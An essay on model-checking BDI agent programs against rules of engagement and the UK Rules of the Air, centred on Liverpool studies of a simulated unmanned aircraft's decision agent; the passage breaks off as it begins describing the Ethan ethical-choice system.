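# Formal verification of rules-of-engagement compliance in autonomous agents

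## Rules of engagement, BDI agents and model checking

Formal verification uses logic and mathematics to show that a program obeys a stated rule in every run of a model. Testing shows only that the program obeyed the rule in the runs someone tried. Engineers use formal verification on software whose failure would be expensive or deadly. Over the past fifteen years or so, a group of researchers, many of them at the University of Liverpool, has extended it to autonomous systems, meaning aircraft, robots and satellites whose software chooses what to do and when without waiting for a human operator.

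Rules of engagement (ROE) are a military authority's orders on when, where, against whom and how its forces may use force. If software chose an armed drone's actions, an engineer might hope to prove beforehand that the software would follow those orders. The value of such a proof would depend on what the orders contain and how the software works.

### Orders and law

Commanders use rules of engagement (ROE) to control their subordinates' use of deadly force. ROE come from governments and commanders, whereas international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, comes from treaties and custom. According to *Rules of Engagement*, a textbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, ROE are not part of IHL and the Geneva Conventions do not mention them.

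ROE must comply with the law, and a standing instruction of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff makes commanders at all levels responsible for issuing rules that do. But ROE are often stricter than the law, for reasons that have little to do with it. The Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter for American military lawyers, mentions the wish to influence world opinion and the wish to keep a conflict from escalating. For example, IHL permits an attack on an enemy gun that stands alone in an open field. If the ROE for that operation withhold air-dropped bombs, a drone that bombs the gun violates its orders without breaking the law, and a proof that the drone complies with IHL would not reveal the violation.

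Some details of American practice matter when turning ROE into logic. Ordinarily a unit may fire in self-defence, in response to a hostile act or to "hostile intent", which means a threat of imminent force. Once the competent authority declares a force hostile, units may engage its members because they belong to it, whatever they are doing, unless they are surrendering or out of the fight through wounds or sickness. An armed man who is off limits under one day's orders can therefore be a lawful target under another day's. Commanders also change the rules during an operation by adding "supplemental measures" that grant or withdraw permission to use particular weapons and tactics, and the Operational Law Handbook warns lawyers that ROE may be quite fluid in the first days.

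Judging whether a threat is imminent means assessing all the facts known to the forces at the time. A programmer can store the result as true or false, but a person or some other part of the system has to make the judgement first.

### A program made of plans

The verification method described here needs what Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), call a rational agent, which is a program with explicit reasons for its choices. The method cannot verify a decision-maker whose reasons are implicit in millions of numerical weights. The usual kind of rational agent is the BDI agent, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are the information it holds about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer supplies the initial beliefs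 and a library of plans.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give an example from disaster relief. One robot searches a grid for people buried under rubble, and another comes to dig them out. Here is a plan from the digging robot's program:

`+!free(human) : { B human(X,Y), B at(X,Y), ~B clear } ← lift(rubble)`

The part before the colon is the event that triggers the plan, in this case the arrival of a new goal, to free the human. The braces hold the guard, a set of conditions on the agent's beliefs: the agent believes there is a human at square (X,Y), believes it is at that square too, and does not believe the rubble is clear. The deeds follow the arrow. This plan has only one, lifting rubble, but other plans have longer lists, and a deed can be an action, a change of belief or a further goal that triggers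 its own plans. The program repeatedly takes in new beliefs from the sensors, selects an intention, finds a plan whose event and guard fit, and carries out the next deed.

In the technical sense used here, an agent "believes" a statement if the statement is in its belief base or follows from that base by the program's rules. The term does not imply that the agent has a mind.

This agent is the decision layer of a larger machine. Fisher and colleagues divide a typical autonomous system into three levels. The bottom level is hardware, such as sensors, motors and propellers. The middle level is continuous control, such as an autopilot that holds a heading. The agent is at the top and acts only when something requires a choice, such as a new destination or a fault. Software between the sensors and the agent has to reduce measurements to plain statements. In a satellite that Dennis and her co-authors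 worked on, the control system used figures like a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent used statements like "a thruster is broken". The sensors and the software that produces these statements make up the perception layer.

The reduction makes verification feasible. An aircraft has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, but the agent almost never bases a choice on an exact sensor reading. Instead, it receives alerts indicating whether thresholds have been crossed, and a finite list of alerts gives a finite set of situations to examine. Fisher and colleagues propose a different kind of scrutiny for each level: formal verification for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control system, and real-world testing for the hardware.

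### Searching every run

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) compares three ways to check that a system has a given property. Testing is fast but leaves some possible runs untried. Theorem proving, in which a mathematician derives the property from a description of the system, covers every possible run but takes expert labour and is hard to automate. Model checking also covers every possible run, and a computer carries it out.

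A model checker explores the states a program can reach. A state is a snapshot of everything that matters in the program at one moment, which for a BDI agent means its beliefs, goals, intentions and pending deeds. Each state leads to the states that can come next, and the path branches where the next step depends on something outside the program, such as whether the camera reports an obstacle. The checker follows one branch until it ends or reaches a state already visited, then backs up to the last untried choice and takes it. As it goes, it looks for a run that breaks the property, a rule the engineer has written in formal logic. If it finds one, it prints that run as a counterexample, and the engineer can trace the error step by step. If it exhausts the branches without finding one, the property holds in every run of the model.

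Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later paper with the same title as the one by Fisher and colleagues, shows this on a toy vehicle with two plans. It should stop if it believes there is an obstacle and follow a path if it believes there is a path. The property to check is that the vehicle tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The vehicle may receive a report of neither, an obstacle only, a path only, or both. If the programmer has put the plans in the wrong order of priority, the first three cases go well and the fourth fails, because the vehicle follows the path into the obstacle. Testing the obstacle and the path separately would miss this error. Dennis reports that errors of this sort, where several things happen at once and the program ranks them wrongly, are typical of what the method finds. An engagement rule with a general permission and a list of exceptions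 is an obvious place for such errors.

Checking every combination of reports leads to state explosion. Two reports give four combinations, and four reports give sixteen. The checker has to consider all sixteen each time the agent acts, which makes 256 possible sequences after two actions and more than a million after five. Many of those sequences end in identical states, which the checker merges, but the growth remains steep. Dennis gives figures for a small program, a simple cruise control with four inputs (safe to accelerate, at the speed limit, driver braking, driver accelerating). One property took 4,906 states and 32 minutes 17 seconds to verify. When her team ruled out some input combinations as unrealistic, this fell to 1,677 states and 8 minutes 22 seconds.

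### Gwendolen, AJPF and the notation

The studies of the rescue robots and the satellite, and several of the aircraft and robot studies, use the same two tools, Gwendolen and Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). Gwendolen is a BDI programming language, and the plan for lifting rubble is written in it. Its interpreter is a Java program, so Dennis and her co-authors could build on an existing model checker, Java PathFinder. Java PathFinder replaces the standard Java virtual machine with one that can step backwards and try another branch. They extended it into AJPF, which can test properties about beliefs, goals and intentions.

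Most model checkers work on a separate description of a program, and an error in that description can hide one in the program itself. AJPF instead executes the agent's own code along every branch, which is called program model checking. This takes more time. In their 2011 paper, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that AJPF is not fast, partly because of Java PathFinder itself and partly because of the extra layer they built on it. They reduce the work where they can, for example by checking the property once per reasoning cycle instead of after every small step.

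AJPF checks the actual agent, but it can run only Java, so the engineer replaces the real world with an environment model that supplies the agent's inputs. The simplest model generates reports at random. The checker treats each random choice as a branch and explores every outcome, so the agent passes only if it behaves properly whatever reports it receives.

Properties use the following symbols.

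| Symbol | Read as |
|---|---|
| □ p | always p (at every moment of the run) |
| ◇ p | eventually p (at some moment of the run) |
| B p | the agent believes p |
| I p | the agent intends p (it has the goal p and has selected a plan for it) |
| ¬, ∧, ∨, ⇒ | not, and, or, if … then |

There are also symbols for goals and for actions. With several agents, a small letter after the B or the I shows whose belief or intention it is. For the searching robot *s*, Dennis and colleagues wrote:

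□(B<sub>s</sub> can_leave ⇒ (B<sub>s</sub> found ∨ B<sub>s</sub> area_empty))

AJPF automatically verified that, whenever the searching robot believes it can leave, it believes it has found the human or it believes the area is empty. In the environment model, the robot's sensors reported a human or no human at random.

The language has gaps that would matter for ROE. It cannot express one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs. It can specify that one event eventually follows another, but not how long after, so it cannot express an order to warn an approaching boat and then hold fire for thirty seconds. Dennis describes how researchers who needed time limits for a convoy of automated cars checked a simplified version of the agent in a different model checker, UppAal, and then proved that the two sets of results could be combined.

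### Choices and outcomes

A proof of the robot's formula leaves open whether there is a survivor under the rubble. The robot may believe the area is empty because its sensors missed someone. Fisher and colleagues accept this and build their position on it. What one can verify, they argue, is that the agent always tries to do the right thing given its beliefs, and never picks an option it believes will end badly. What then happens in the world is outside the proof. They express the ideal as follows:

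B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends φ. (AJPF cannot check this line as it stands, since its B applies only to simple statements. In practice the engineer writes a plain belief such as "this route is unsafe" and checks that no intention goes with it.)

Their first reason is that no model of the real world is exact, so a proof about real outcomes always rests on guesses about how the world behaves, and those guesses tend to sit deep in the model where a reader will not see them. Their second reason is an analogy with people. We call a person's conduct safe if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see, even if it turned out badly. Aircraft certification usually just assumes that a properly informed pilot will act to preserve the aircraft, whereas an inspector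 can check this for a BDI agent.

The practical reason seems to me-free of serious objection.

This is hard to fault, but the analogy with people is weaker, because we also judge people by whether they tried to find out. Having no belief about who was in a doorway does not excuse a soldier who fires without looking. An engineer can partly meet this objection by adding a property about searching, for instance that the agent never intends to fire unless it believes it has completed a search for civilians. That property does not establish whether the search was any good, which depends on the sensors.

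Despite its limits, the method can find real faults. The satellite code had already been implemented and tested when the team began to verify it. They could not prove that the satellite would always stay on its path, since that would assume too much about space, but they could prove that it would form an intention to return if it believed it had left. A stronger claim, that it would always get back eventually, failed in the checker, which exposed several bugs. In one, an order to move elsewhere arrived while the satellite was recovering from a broken fuel line, and the agent tried to go to two places at once.

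Proving outcomes from an agent's choices requires added assumptions, as the rescue example shows. Dennis and colleagues first checked that if a searching robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square of a three-by-three grid. They then assumed that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two share a square, that it is always right about its own position, and that the human stays still. From this result and these assumptions, they derived that the robot will eventually find the human. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the human might keep missing each other.

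Assumptions can also enter a proof unnoticed when they are added to limit the number of states. In the cruise-control study, the shorter check assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once and accelerate only when it is safe. Dennis and her colleagues then removed the feature that let the software override an unsafe driver. The check with random inputs could detect the resulting fault, but the program still passed the shorter check. Their remedy was a runtime monitor, a program that watches the inputs during operation and raises a warning when they violate the proof's assumptions. The monitor raised this warning in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at will. They left open what the vehicle should do after the warning, which would be a large part of the problem for a weapon.

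### Whether the rule is the right one

A model checker can verify whether a system meets its specification, but it cannot validate that the specification is what people wanted. For example, the robot's formula is satisfied by a robot that never comes to believe it can leave, and by one that sits still until its battery dies. Similarly, a weapon that never fires complies with any rule of the form "do not fire unless". To exclude such cases, the engineer has to add "eventually" properties that specify what the system must get done.

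Smaller slips are harder to spot. Take the American rule on declared hostile forces, which one might write like this:

□(I engage ⇒ (B declared_hostile ∧ ¬B surrendering))

Suppose the rule is formalized as a requirement that the agent intend to engage only if it believes the target belongs to a declared hostile force and does not believe the target is surrendering. An agent that cannot detect surrender always meets the second condition, because it never believes that anyone is surrendering. If the formula instead required the agent to believe that the target is *not* surrendering, this agent would have to hold its fire. Specialists can miss this distinction too. Dennis and colleagues write their general safety property as □B¬bad, which requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, but explain it in words as the agent never believing that something bad happens. The verbal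 version is weaker, and an agent with no information would meet it.

The choice between the two versions belongs to the commander and the lawyer, who would need to understand the formula to make it. The Operational Law Handbook already states that lawyers and operators must "speak the same language" for ROE to work, and formal logic would add to what they both have to understand.

### Why the evidence is civil

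The approach still has advocates. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) recommend using a BDI agent for a robot's executive decisions and limiting machine learning to narrower jobs such as classifying images. One of their reasons is that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation, and does so beforehand, so the checking doesn't slow the robot down. They also suggest translating the verified properties into ordinary language, which would help with validation by letting people without formal training compare the properties with what they asked for. The paper illustrates the proposed design with a rover inspecting drums in a nuclear waste store, but the design had not yet been built. Luckcuck and Farrell have also worked with Dennis on verification, so the recommendation comes from within the field.

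No known public study has model-checked a fielded weapon against the ROE of a real operation, though armed forces may have done so in secret. The main reason for this gap is probably that the rules themselves are secret. The American standing rules are classified SECRET apart from some general parts, and the Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* explains that most governments keep their detailed rules secret because an opponent could exploit the limits. A researcher cannot publish a convincing proof without publishing the rule. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, a public guide to drafting ROE for exercises, war games and operations, could supply sample rules to practise on, though these would not be orders in force. In civil aviation, by contrast, the rules are public, and anyone who wants an unmanned aircraft approved has to show the regulator that it is as safe as a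 manned one.

The logical form of civil rules carries over well enough to military ones, since both tie what the agent may intend to what it believes. The main difference is that an enemy will try to deceive the agent's sensors, which other air traffic does not do. A check with random inputs handles this better than one might expect, because it includes every false report an enemy could induce and shows that the agent follows its rule on each of them. A check that saves time by excluding "unrealistic" combinations of inputs loses this protection, and an opponent who learned which combinations were excluded would know which ones to stage.

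## An unmanned aircraft checked against the Rules of the Air

British pilots must follow the Rules of the Air, regulations of about 15,000 words on who gives way to whom, how low an aircraft may fly and when it needs permission to move. Regulators assume a licensed pilot will obey these rules, but when software makes the pilot's decisions, they need evidence that it will obey them too. Between 2011 and 2014, a team from the University of Liverpool and the Virtual Engineering Centre at Daresbury tried to supply some of that evidence with a model checker. Officials had written the Rules in ordinary language for people to interpret, so the team had to translate them into logic. Anyone who wants to verify compliance with ROE has much the same problem.

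In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues checked a simulated controller against three rules. It had to turn right when another aircraft approached head-on, make no right turns near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and taxi only with permission. They wrote the controller twice, once for the established model checker SPIN and once as a BDI agent with 44 Gwendolen plans, which they checked with AJPF. SPIN took milliseconds per rule and AJPF took minutes or hours, but SPIN has no operators for beliefs and intentions. After both versions passed, the team planted an error so that the agent no longer ranked avoiding a collision above steering its route. Near an aerodrome, it would start turning right to avoid an approaching object and then turn left to navigate. AJPF detected the error when it checked the head-on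 rule.

Webster, Cameron and colleagues later checked 23 properties of a fuller agent, which they call the Executive, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014).

### The Executive and its subsystems

The Executive flies VEC123, an aircraft that exists only as a computer model, through simulated British airspace. It divides a mission into eleven flight phases, from waiting at the ramp to taxiing in at the destination. One phase, "emergency avoid", is for getting out of another aircraft's way.

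Seven subsystems connect the Executive to everything else. Six report on fuel, position, the state of the vehicle, air traffic control messages, nearby aircraft (through a detect-and-avoid sensor), and surroundings such as weather and closed airspace. The seventh, the Planner, works out routes. At the start of a mission, the Executive requests the flight phase, fuel level, position and clearance to taxi, then passes the results to the Planner, which returns a taxi route. The Executive selects the phase and approves the route but doesn't calculate turns, and the flight control system moves the aircraft.

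The Executive polls the subsystems, requesting a report from each in turn, and the subsystems do not send reports unprompted. Webster and colleagues chose this design so that a burst of messages could not overwhelm the agent, and because it gives the checker fewer states to search. However, an alert about an approaching aircraft has to wait until the Executive next polls the sensor, and none of the 23 properties limits that wait.

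Eight of the properties come from the Rules of the Air. The other fifteen concern airmanship, what people expect of a competent pilot beyond the written rules. This can include breaking a rule when obeying it would be dangerous. No official document defines airmanship, so the team interviewed experts and wrote requirements from their answers.

### The head-on rule becomes a formula

Rule 10 of *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007* (2007) applies when two aircraft in the air approach head-on, or nearly so, and there is a danger of collision. In that case "each shall alter its course to the right". The 2014 study translates this as:

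□(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

Whenever the Executive believes an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it is in the emergency-avoid phase. Most of the legal rule's content lies outside this property.

| Part of the rule | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Approaching head-on, or nearly so | The sensor decides, and the agent receives a single belief |
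| Danger of collision | Included in the same belief |
| Each aircraft | The formula covers only the Executive's own aircraft |
| Shall alter its course | The agent changes its phase, and other components change the course |
| To the right | The Planner chooses the direction |
| In time to avoid a collision | "Eventually", with no limit |

Webster and colleagues consider the translation adequate because, once the phase changes, the Planner will calculate a route that steers right and around the intruder. The Planner may well do this, but they did not verify it. If an engineer replaced the Planner with one that always steered left, the Executive would still pass verification.

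The formula of 2011 was closer to the law:

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

The formula specifies the direction, and because it has no "eventually", the two beliefs must hold at the same moment. But it doesn't cover the interval between the sensor's alert and the turn. The alert first arrives as a different belief, which the formula does not mention. The agent's plan for handling an approaching object then sets the direction to the right, and only afterwards adds the belief objectIsApproaching. The check therefore shows only that the agent keeps to the right once it has started to turn, which was enough to catch the planted error. An engineer can see this limit only by reading the formula next to the code.

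The missing deadline is a feature of a very common type of formula. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023), a review of ways to write requirements for such systems, calls this type the response pattern, in which Q eventually follows whenever P happens. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 150 knots each would close a gap of 20,000 feet in about forty seconds. An Executive that took a minute to change phase would still satisfy the formula, even though the collision or near miss would already have happened. Sogokon and colleagues describe logics in which "eventually" carries a time limit, but AJPF's language has no such limits. Webster and colleagues leave time limits to future work with other checkers. They illustrate the difficulty with another rule, which requires an aircraft to clear the landing area as soon as possible after touching down.

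Webster and colleagues use the same formula for two further duties as for the head-on rule, so the three verified rules rest on one result. Rule 8(1) requires the commander to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, even when air traffic control has cleared the flight. Webster and colleagues reason that the Executive satisfies this rule by changing phase, because that is the only thing it can do about an intruder. The argument works for this design but would no longer hold if the agent had another option, such as a radio warning. The formula fits rule 8(2) less well. That rule prohibits flying so close to other aircraft that a danger of collision arises, whereas the formula concerns what happens after the sensor has reported an intruder. The team covers the gap by assuming that the sensor detects every intruder and that the Planner's routes always keep clear of other aircraft.

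### Exceptions and changes of wording

The head-on rule in the 2007 text requires a right turn without exception, but pilots make an exception when the other aircraft drops its left wing. That aircraft is probably about to turn left, so turning right would make a collision more likely. In the 2011 study, the team added plans that let the agent consider the other aircraft's apparent intention and turn left in this case. The agent then violated the original formula, so the team replaced it with separate formulas for when the other aircraft intends to go right, when it intends to go left, and when its intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three. Webster and colleagues argue that there is no real conflict with the law, because a human pilot would do the same.

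The engineers are probably right about pilots, but they changed the rule after the program had broken it, based on their own reading of what the rule must mean. The British military has written a similar exception into its regulation *Rules of the Air*, under which pilots are to turn right "unless to do so would force a crossing of flight paths". The same left turn can therefore comply with the military text and breach the civil one, if the civil one is read literally, and model checking cannot resolve that conflict.

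Rule 12, on flying near aerodromes, applies near any place that the commander "knows, or ought reasonably to know" to be an aerodrome. The formula includes only B nearAerodrome, the agent's belief that it is near one, and omits what the agent ought to know. An agent with an out-of-date map has no such belief and can turn right over an aerodrome without violating the formula, although a human commander with the same map might well be breaking the law. As with the soldier who fires without looking, the engineer would have to add a duty to check, here a requirement to consult a current map before take-off.

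Rules also change after an engineer has encoded them. The 2007 text of the head-on rule used "course", but the version on the website of the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, uses "heading" (*SERA.3210 Right-of-way*). Heading is the direction in which the nose points, course is roughly the path over the ground, and the two differ in a crosswind. The difference hardly matters in most head-on encounters, but a formula containing direction(right) does not show whether the programmer meant heading or course.

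### Permission, weather and attention

The rule against taxiing without permission becomes □(B taxying ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven), and the rules for lining up on the runway and taking off have parallel formulas. These are among the simplest in the study. They don't need an "eventually" operator because they forbid an action rather than require one.

The formula for the weather rule has the opposite error and is stricter than the law. Under the law, an aircraft that cannot reach its destination's controllers by radio may not take off if the destination aerodrome lies in a control zone and the forecast there is bad enough. The law lets the aircraft leave once the forecast improves, but the formula requires any aircraft that meets these conditions at the ramp to stay there forever. The formula also omits the law's exception for a commander who obtains permission from the destination before take-off.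 For a civil aircraft, the extra strictness means a cancelled flight, but ROE often include a right to fire in self-defence, and an over-strict translation of that right could leave a unit unable to protect itself.

Several of the airmanship requirements are about paying attention. The experts said that a commander must attend to instructions from air traffic control. This became □◇B polled(atc): however long the run, the Executive will again come to believe that it has polled the air traffic control subsystem. There are similar formulas for fuel, position, weather and so on. They guarantee that the agent keeps asking. Whether it does anything with the answer is a separate matter, and for notices of closed airspace the team checked that too. A weak version requires only that, after a notice, the Executive eventually believes it has put a diversion into effect. The strong version follows the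 actions: the Executive asks the Planner for a new route, receives one and sends the order to fly it. Using A for "the agent does", and shortening the messages, it runs:

□(B closure ⇒ ◇(A request_route ∧ ◇(B route_received ∧ ◇A order_route)))

Nothing prevented the same treatment of the head-on rule, at least as far as the request to the Planner.

A few requirements would not occur to someone writing rules for human pilots. The Executive must pursue its mission until it believes the mission is complete, and then stop. Webster and colleagues note that the requirement to stop seems too obvious to state for a person but must be written down for software. They also admit that the requirement to continue until completion is severe, because it doesn't let the agent give up on a mission that has become impossible. A military agent with a goal to destroy a launcher would need rules for what to do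 once the launcher is destroyed and what to do if destroying it becomes impossible.

### The 500-foot test

One of the Rules on low flying forbids flying within 500 feet of "any person, vessel, vehicle or structure" without written permission from the CAA. The team assumed that a safe distance between aircraft is also at least 500 feet and applied that figure throughout the flight. This gave "danger of collision" a numerical value that the law does not give it. British military practice departs from the civil rules on low flying, so a military version would have needed a different source for the number.

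The ordinary environment model contains no distances. The sensor either raises a 500-foot alert or does not, and the checker tries both. This is enough to show that the Executive responds to the alert, but not that the aircraft stays 500 feet away. To show that, the team needed a model that includes positions. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, had introduced this approach in 2012.

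The team started from a manoeuvre recorded in a flight simulator. VEC123 cruises straight and level while an intruder approaches head-on without changing course. At 20,000 feet the sensor detects the intruder, the Executive switches to emergency avoid, and VEC123 turns right. Once the intruder has passed out of range, VEC123 turns left and resumes its route. The team rebuilt this encounter as a small Java model with heading, speed, latitude and longitude, kept both aircraft at the same constant altitude, and reduced the Executive to the plans it needed for avoidance. The property was □¬B separationUnsafe, meaning that the agent never believes separation is unsafe. The environment model adds the belief separationUnsafe exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet, so the agent's belief about separation is correct by construction.

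With one intruder and one sensor range, only one run is possible. Webster and colleagues concede that this looks like an ordinary test, but they point out that AJPF checks every step of the run against a formal property and prints a trace if the property fails. It is still a test of a single encounter. They then let the sensor range vary from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, about a thousand cases, and the property held in all of them. The intruder's starting point, speed and heading stayed the same throughout.

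The team also compared the model with the simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. Much of the difference came from the turns. The modelled aircraft switched instantly to a new heading about ten degrees to the right, while the simulated one turned at 0.83 degrees per second and took about thirteen seconds. After the team added this turn rate, the model's closest approach fell to 929 feet. They suggested that the remaining 109 feet might come from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which they did not model. They then repeated the check over the whole set of sensor ranges, and it passed again.

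Both versions of the model erred on the dangerous side by putting the aircraft further apart than the simulator did. A model that overstates separation by 109 feet could report 550 feet in a case where the simulator would show a violation. The published separations are all for the longest sensor range, so they do not show how close the shorter ranges came to the limit. A rough geometric estimate suggests that the error made no difference here. For a given change of heading, the sideways distance is roughly proportional to the warning distance, so a sixth less range should reduce the simulated separation by about 140 to 190 feet and leave it above 600. With a faster intruder or a shorter-range sensor, an error of this size could cause the model to miss a violation.

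### Detail against coverage

A more realistic environment model does not always give a more reliable proof, as Webster and colleagues explain. Suppose the agent's only input is one bit from the sensor, intruder or no intruder. A checker that tries both values at every opportunity covers everything the agent could do in response, so adding physics to the model cannot produce further behaviour, but it can remove some. If the intruders in a detailed model never approach head-on, the sensor never fires, and the checker never reaches the part of the program that deals with head-on approaches. A formula that begins "whenever the agent believes there is an intruder" then holds trivially, because the agent never has that belief.

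A coarse model therefore covers more of the agent's behaviour but cannot handle distances, speeds or times. A detailed model can, but only for the encounters someone has included, so it does not replace the coarse one. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models at different levels of detail and letting the checker vary more of the numbers, although this makes runs longer. For a weapon, a coarse model would suit a rule such as "no engagement without permission", but a rule about keeping strikes a set distance from a hospital would need a detailed model that includes positions.

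### The fuel reading that stayed

When the team first checked the Executive, most of the properties held and some failed. The failure that they describe in detail concerned fuel. Each reading arrives as a belief with two numbers, the level in litres and a count of the messages so far. The Executive should delete a reading once it has served its purpose, because otherwise the next one will sit beside it and the agent will believe that it has two different amounts of fuel. The property was:

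□(B fuel(level,L,N) ⇒ ◇¬B fuel(level,L,N))

One property required the Executive to eventually drop any belief it held about its fuel level. AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds, having explored 28 new states.

The short error report did not show the cause, so the team reran the check in a slower mode that prints the agent's beliefs and intentions at each stage. In the state where the property failed, the agent held the belief fuel(level,200,2), a reading of 200 litres from the second fuel message. It also believed that it was waiting at the ramp at Sumburgh, its destination, so the reading had remained after the mission ended.

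This pointed to the plans for approach and landing, so the team checked those first. They were correct. After landing, the Executive requested a fuel reading, used it to plan the taxi route and deleted it. Going through the rest of the code, the team found three places where the Executive received a reading but only two where it deleted one. The missing deletion belonged at the start of the mission, after the Executive had planned its taxi route to the runway. The team added one deed to one plan to delete the reading once the Planner had replied. The repeat check explored 365 new states and found no errors. It took 1 hour 58 minutes 46 seconds, much longer than the failed check, which had stopped at the first violation.

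Simulated flights had not exposed the bug because the team always gave VEC123 enough fuel, so it made no difference which of two readings the agent used. The bug would have been dangerous on a flight short of fuel near its destination, where an old, higher reading could lead the Executive to approve an approach the aircraft could not complete. To find the bug in simulation, a tester would have had to think of that scenario. The checker found it without any shortage of fuel because the property concerned the agent's record-keeping rather than the consequences of an error in it.

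Safety requires that the Executive never hold two fuel levels at once, which the property still does not guarantee. An agent that kept every reading until the end of the flight and then deleted them all would satisfy the formula despite flying with several fuel levels. A more direct property would forbid believing two different levels at the same moment, without using "eventually".

### What the checks take for granted

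Webster and colleagues attach notes to the properties explaining why each formula captures its rule, and the notes are candid about what they assume. Taken together, the assumptions are:

- The sensors are accurate. The detect-and-avoid sensor notices every intruder, the fuel sensor does not repeat old readings, and the environment subsystem issues no false notices.
- The air traffic control subsystem passes on any new instruction as soon as the Executive polls it.
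- The Planner steers to the right of a head-on intruder, keeps its routes clear of other aircraft, uses only parts of the aerodrome for which the aircraft has clearance, and reports a better route when one becomes necessary.
- The flight control system flies the route it receives and does not, for example, take off when the order was to taxi.
- The requirements are the right ones, and the formulas translate them correctly.

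The team also assumes that a remote pilot can take control at any time, although the model does not include one. They mention that model checking can account for inaccurate sensors. A companion report added probabilities to the aircraft model, but the 23 properties do not depend on that work.

Other specialists could test the sensors and the Planner, but the proof says less about compliance with a rule when more of that compliance is assumed of those components. The Executive does most of what the taxi rule requires, so the proof for that rule is strong. For the head-on rule, the sensor detects the danger, the Planner chooses the direction, and the Executive passes a message from one to the other. The simulator's sensor was also a placeholder that reported any aircraft within 20,000 feet, whether or not it was on a collision course.

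Sogokon and colleagues, who were not part of the team, review the 2011 study and identify the same two weak points: whether the formulas match the intended meaning of the text, and whether the model matches the real aircraft. They also doubt that anyone could practically formalise the Rules in full, though Liu, a master's student at Liverpool, put sixty of them into temporal logic without checking an aircraft against them. Even a complete set would not have been enough for a regulator to accept the evidence, because AJPF itself would first have to pass an assessment as a certification tool. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a later paper by Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, still treats certifying an autonomous aircraft for civil airspace as an open question.

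### Lessons for encoding rules of engagement

Someone encoding ROE could start with the layout of the 2014 study, which gives the legal text, the formula, and a note on why the formula captures the text and under what assumptions. That layout made every criticism above possible. A military lawyer who cannot read temporal logic could still read the note and object to it. NASA's FRET tool, which Sogokon and colleagues describe, might also help because it lets people write requirements in a restricted form of English and translates them into logic, but it would not detect a missing exception.

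The taxi rule is the best model for the formulas themselves. Take an invented order that a drone may fire on a vessel only with the commander's permission, which the commander can withdraw. One might be tempted to use the response pattern, so that after a withdrawal the drone eventually enters a hold-fire phase. That would allow it to keep shooting in the meantime. A prohibition on the action avoids the problem:

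□(A fire ⇒ (B permission ∧ ¬B withdrawn))

A prohibition on firing needs no deadline, because it applies at the moment of firing. Many engagement rules are prohibitions of this kind, and they suit AJPF better than the head-on rule did. Duties to act, such as giving a warning or breaking off an attack within a set time, still need a checker that handles time.

The fuel bug would matter more here than in civil aviation because ROE change during an operation. If a permission given in the morning stays in the belief base after it is withdrawn at noon, the fault is the same as the leftover fuel reading. The encoder should therefore check that the agent never holds an old order alongside the new one. The formula above also does not protect against a withdrawal that has arrived by radio but that the agent has not yet polled. The Executive had to have a fuel reading before it taxied, cruised or began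 its approach. Similarly, a weapon could be required to poll for the current orders immediately before each shot, which would shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

When a sensible program violates a formula, the engineer should consult whoever issued the order before changing the program or the formula. The encoder should also avoid leaving a rule's key word to a component outside the proof, as happened with "right". Planting errors, as the team did in 2011, is an easy way to find such gaps. The engineer can replace the component that selects the target with one that selects the wrong target and run the check again. If the agent still passes, the check has not verified that part of the rule.

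## An aircraft that must choose which rule to break

The checks on the Executive covered the rules one at a time, on the assumption that the aircraft could obey each of them. But if the brakes fail as an unmanned aircraft lines up for take-off, it may hit something whichever way it steers. A program made only of prohibitions is no use then, because it forbids every option. When the aircraft can't keep all its rules, it might still be possible to prove that it breaks the least important ones.

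Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, of the Liverpool group, built a system called Ethan for this purpose. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), they presented a prototype and assumed that it would fly only in civilian settings. In a later journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), they claim to prove that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

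### When the ordinary plans run out

Ethan extends the Gwendolen language, and an Ethan agent usually behaves like any other Gwendolen agent. The 2013 paper assumes that the agent's ordinary plans are already ethical because someone has verified them against the Rules of the Air. The agent uses ethical ranking only when it has no plan for its current goal or has tried its plan without success. Ethan records the plans it has used for each goal and does not use one twice.

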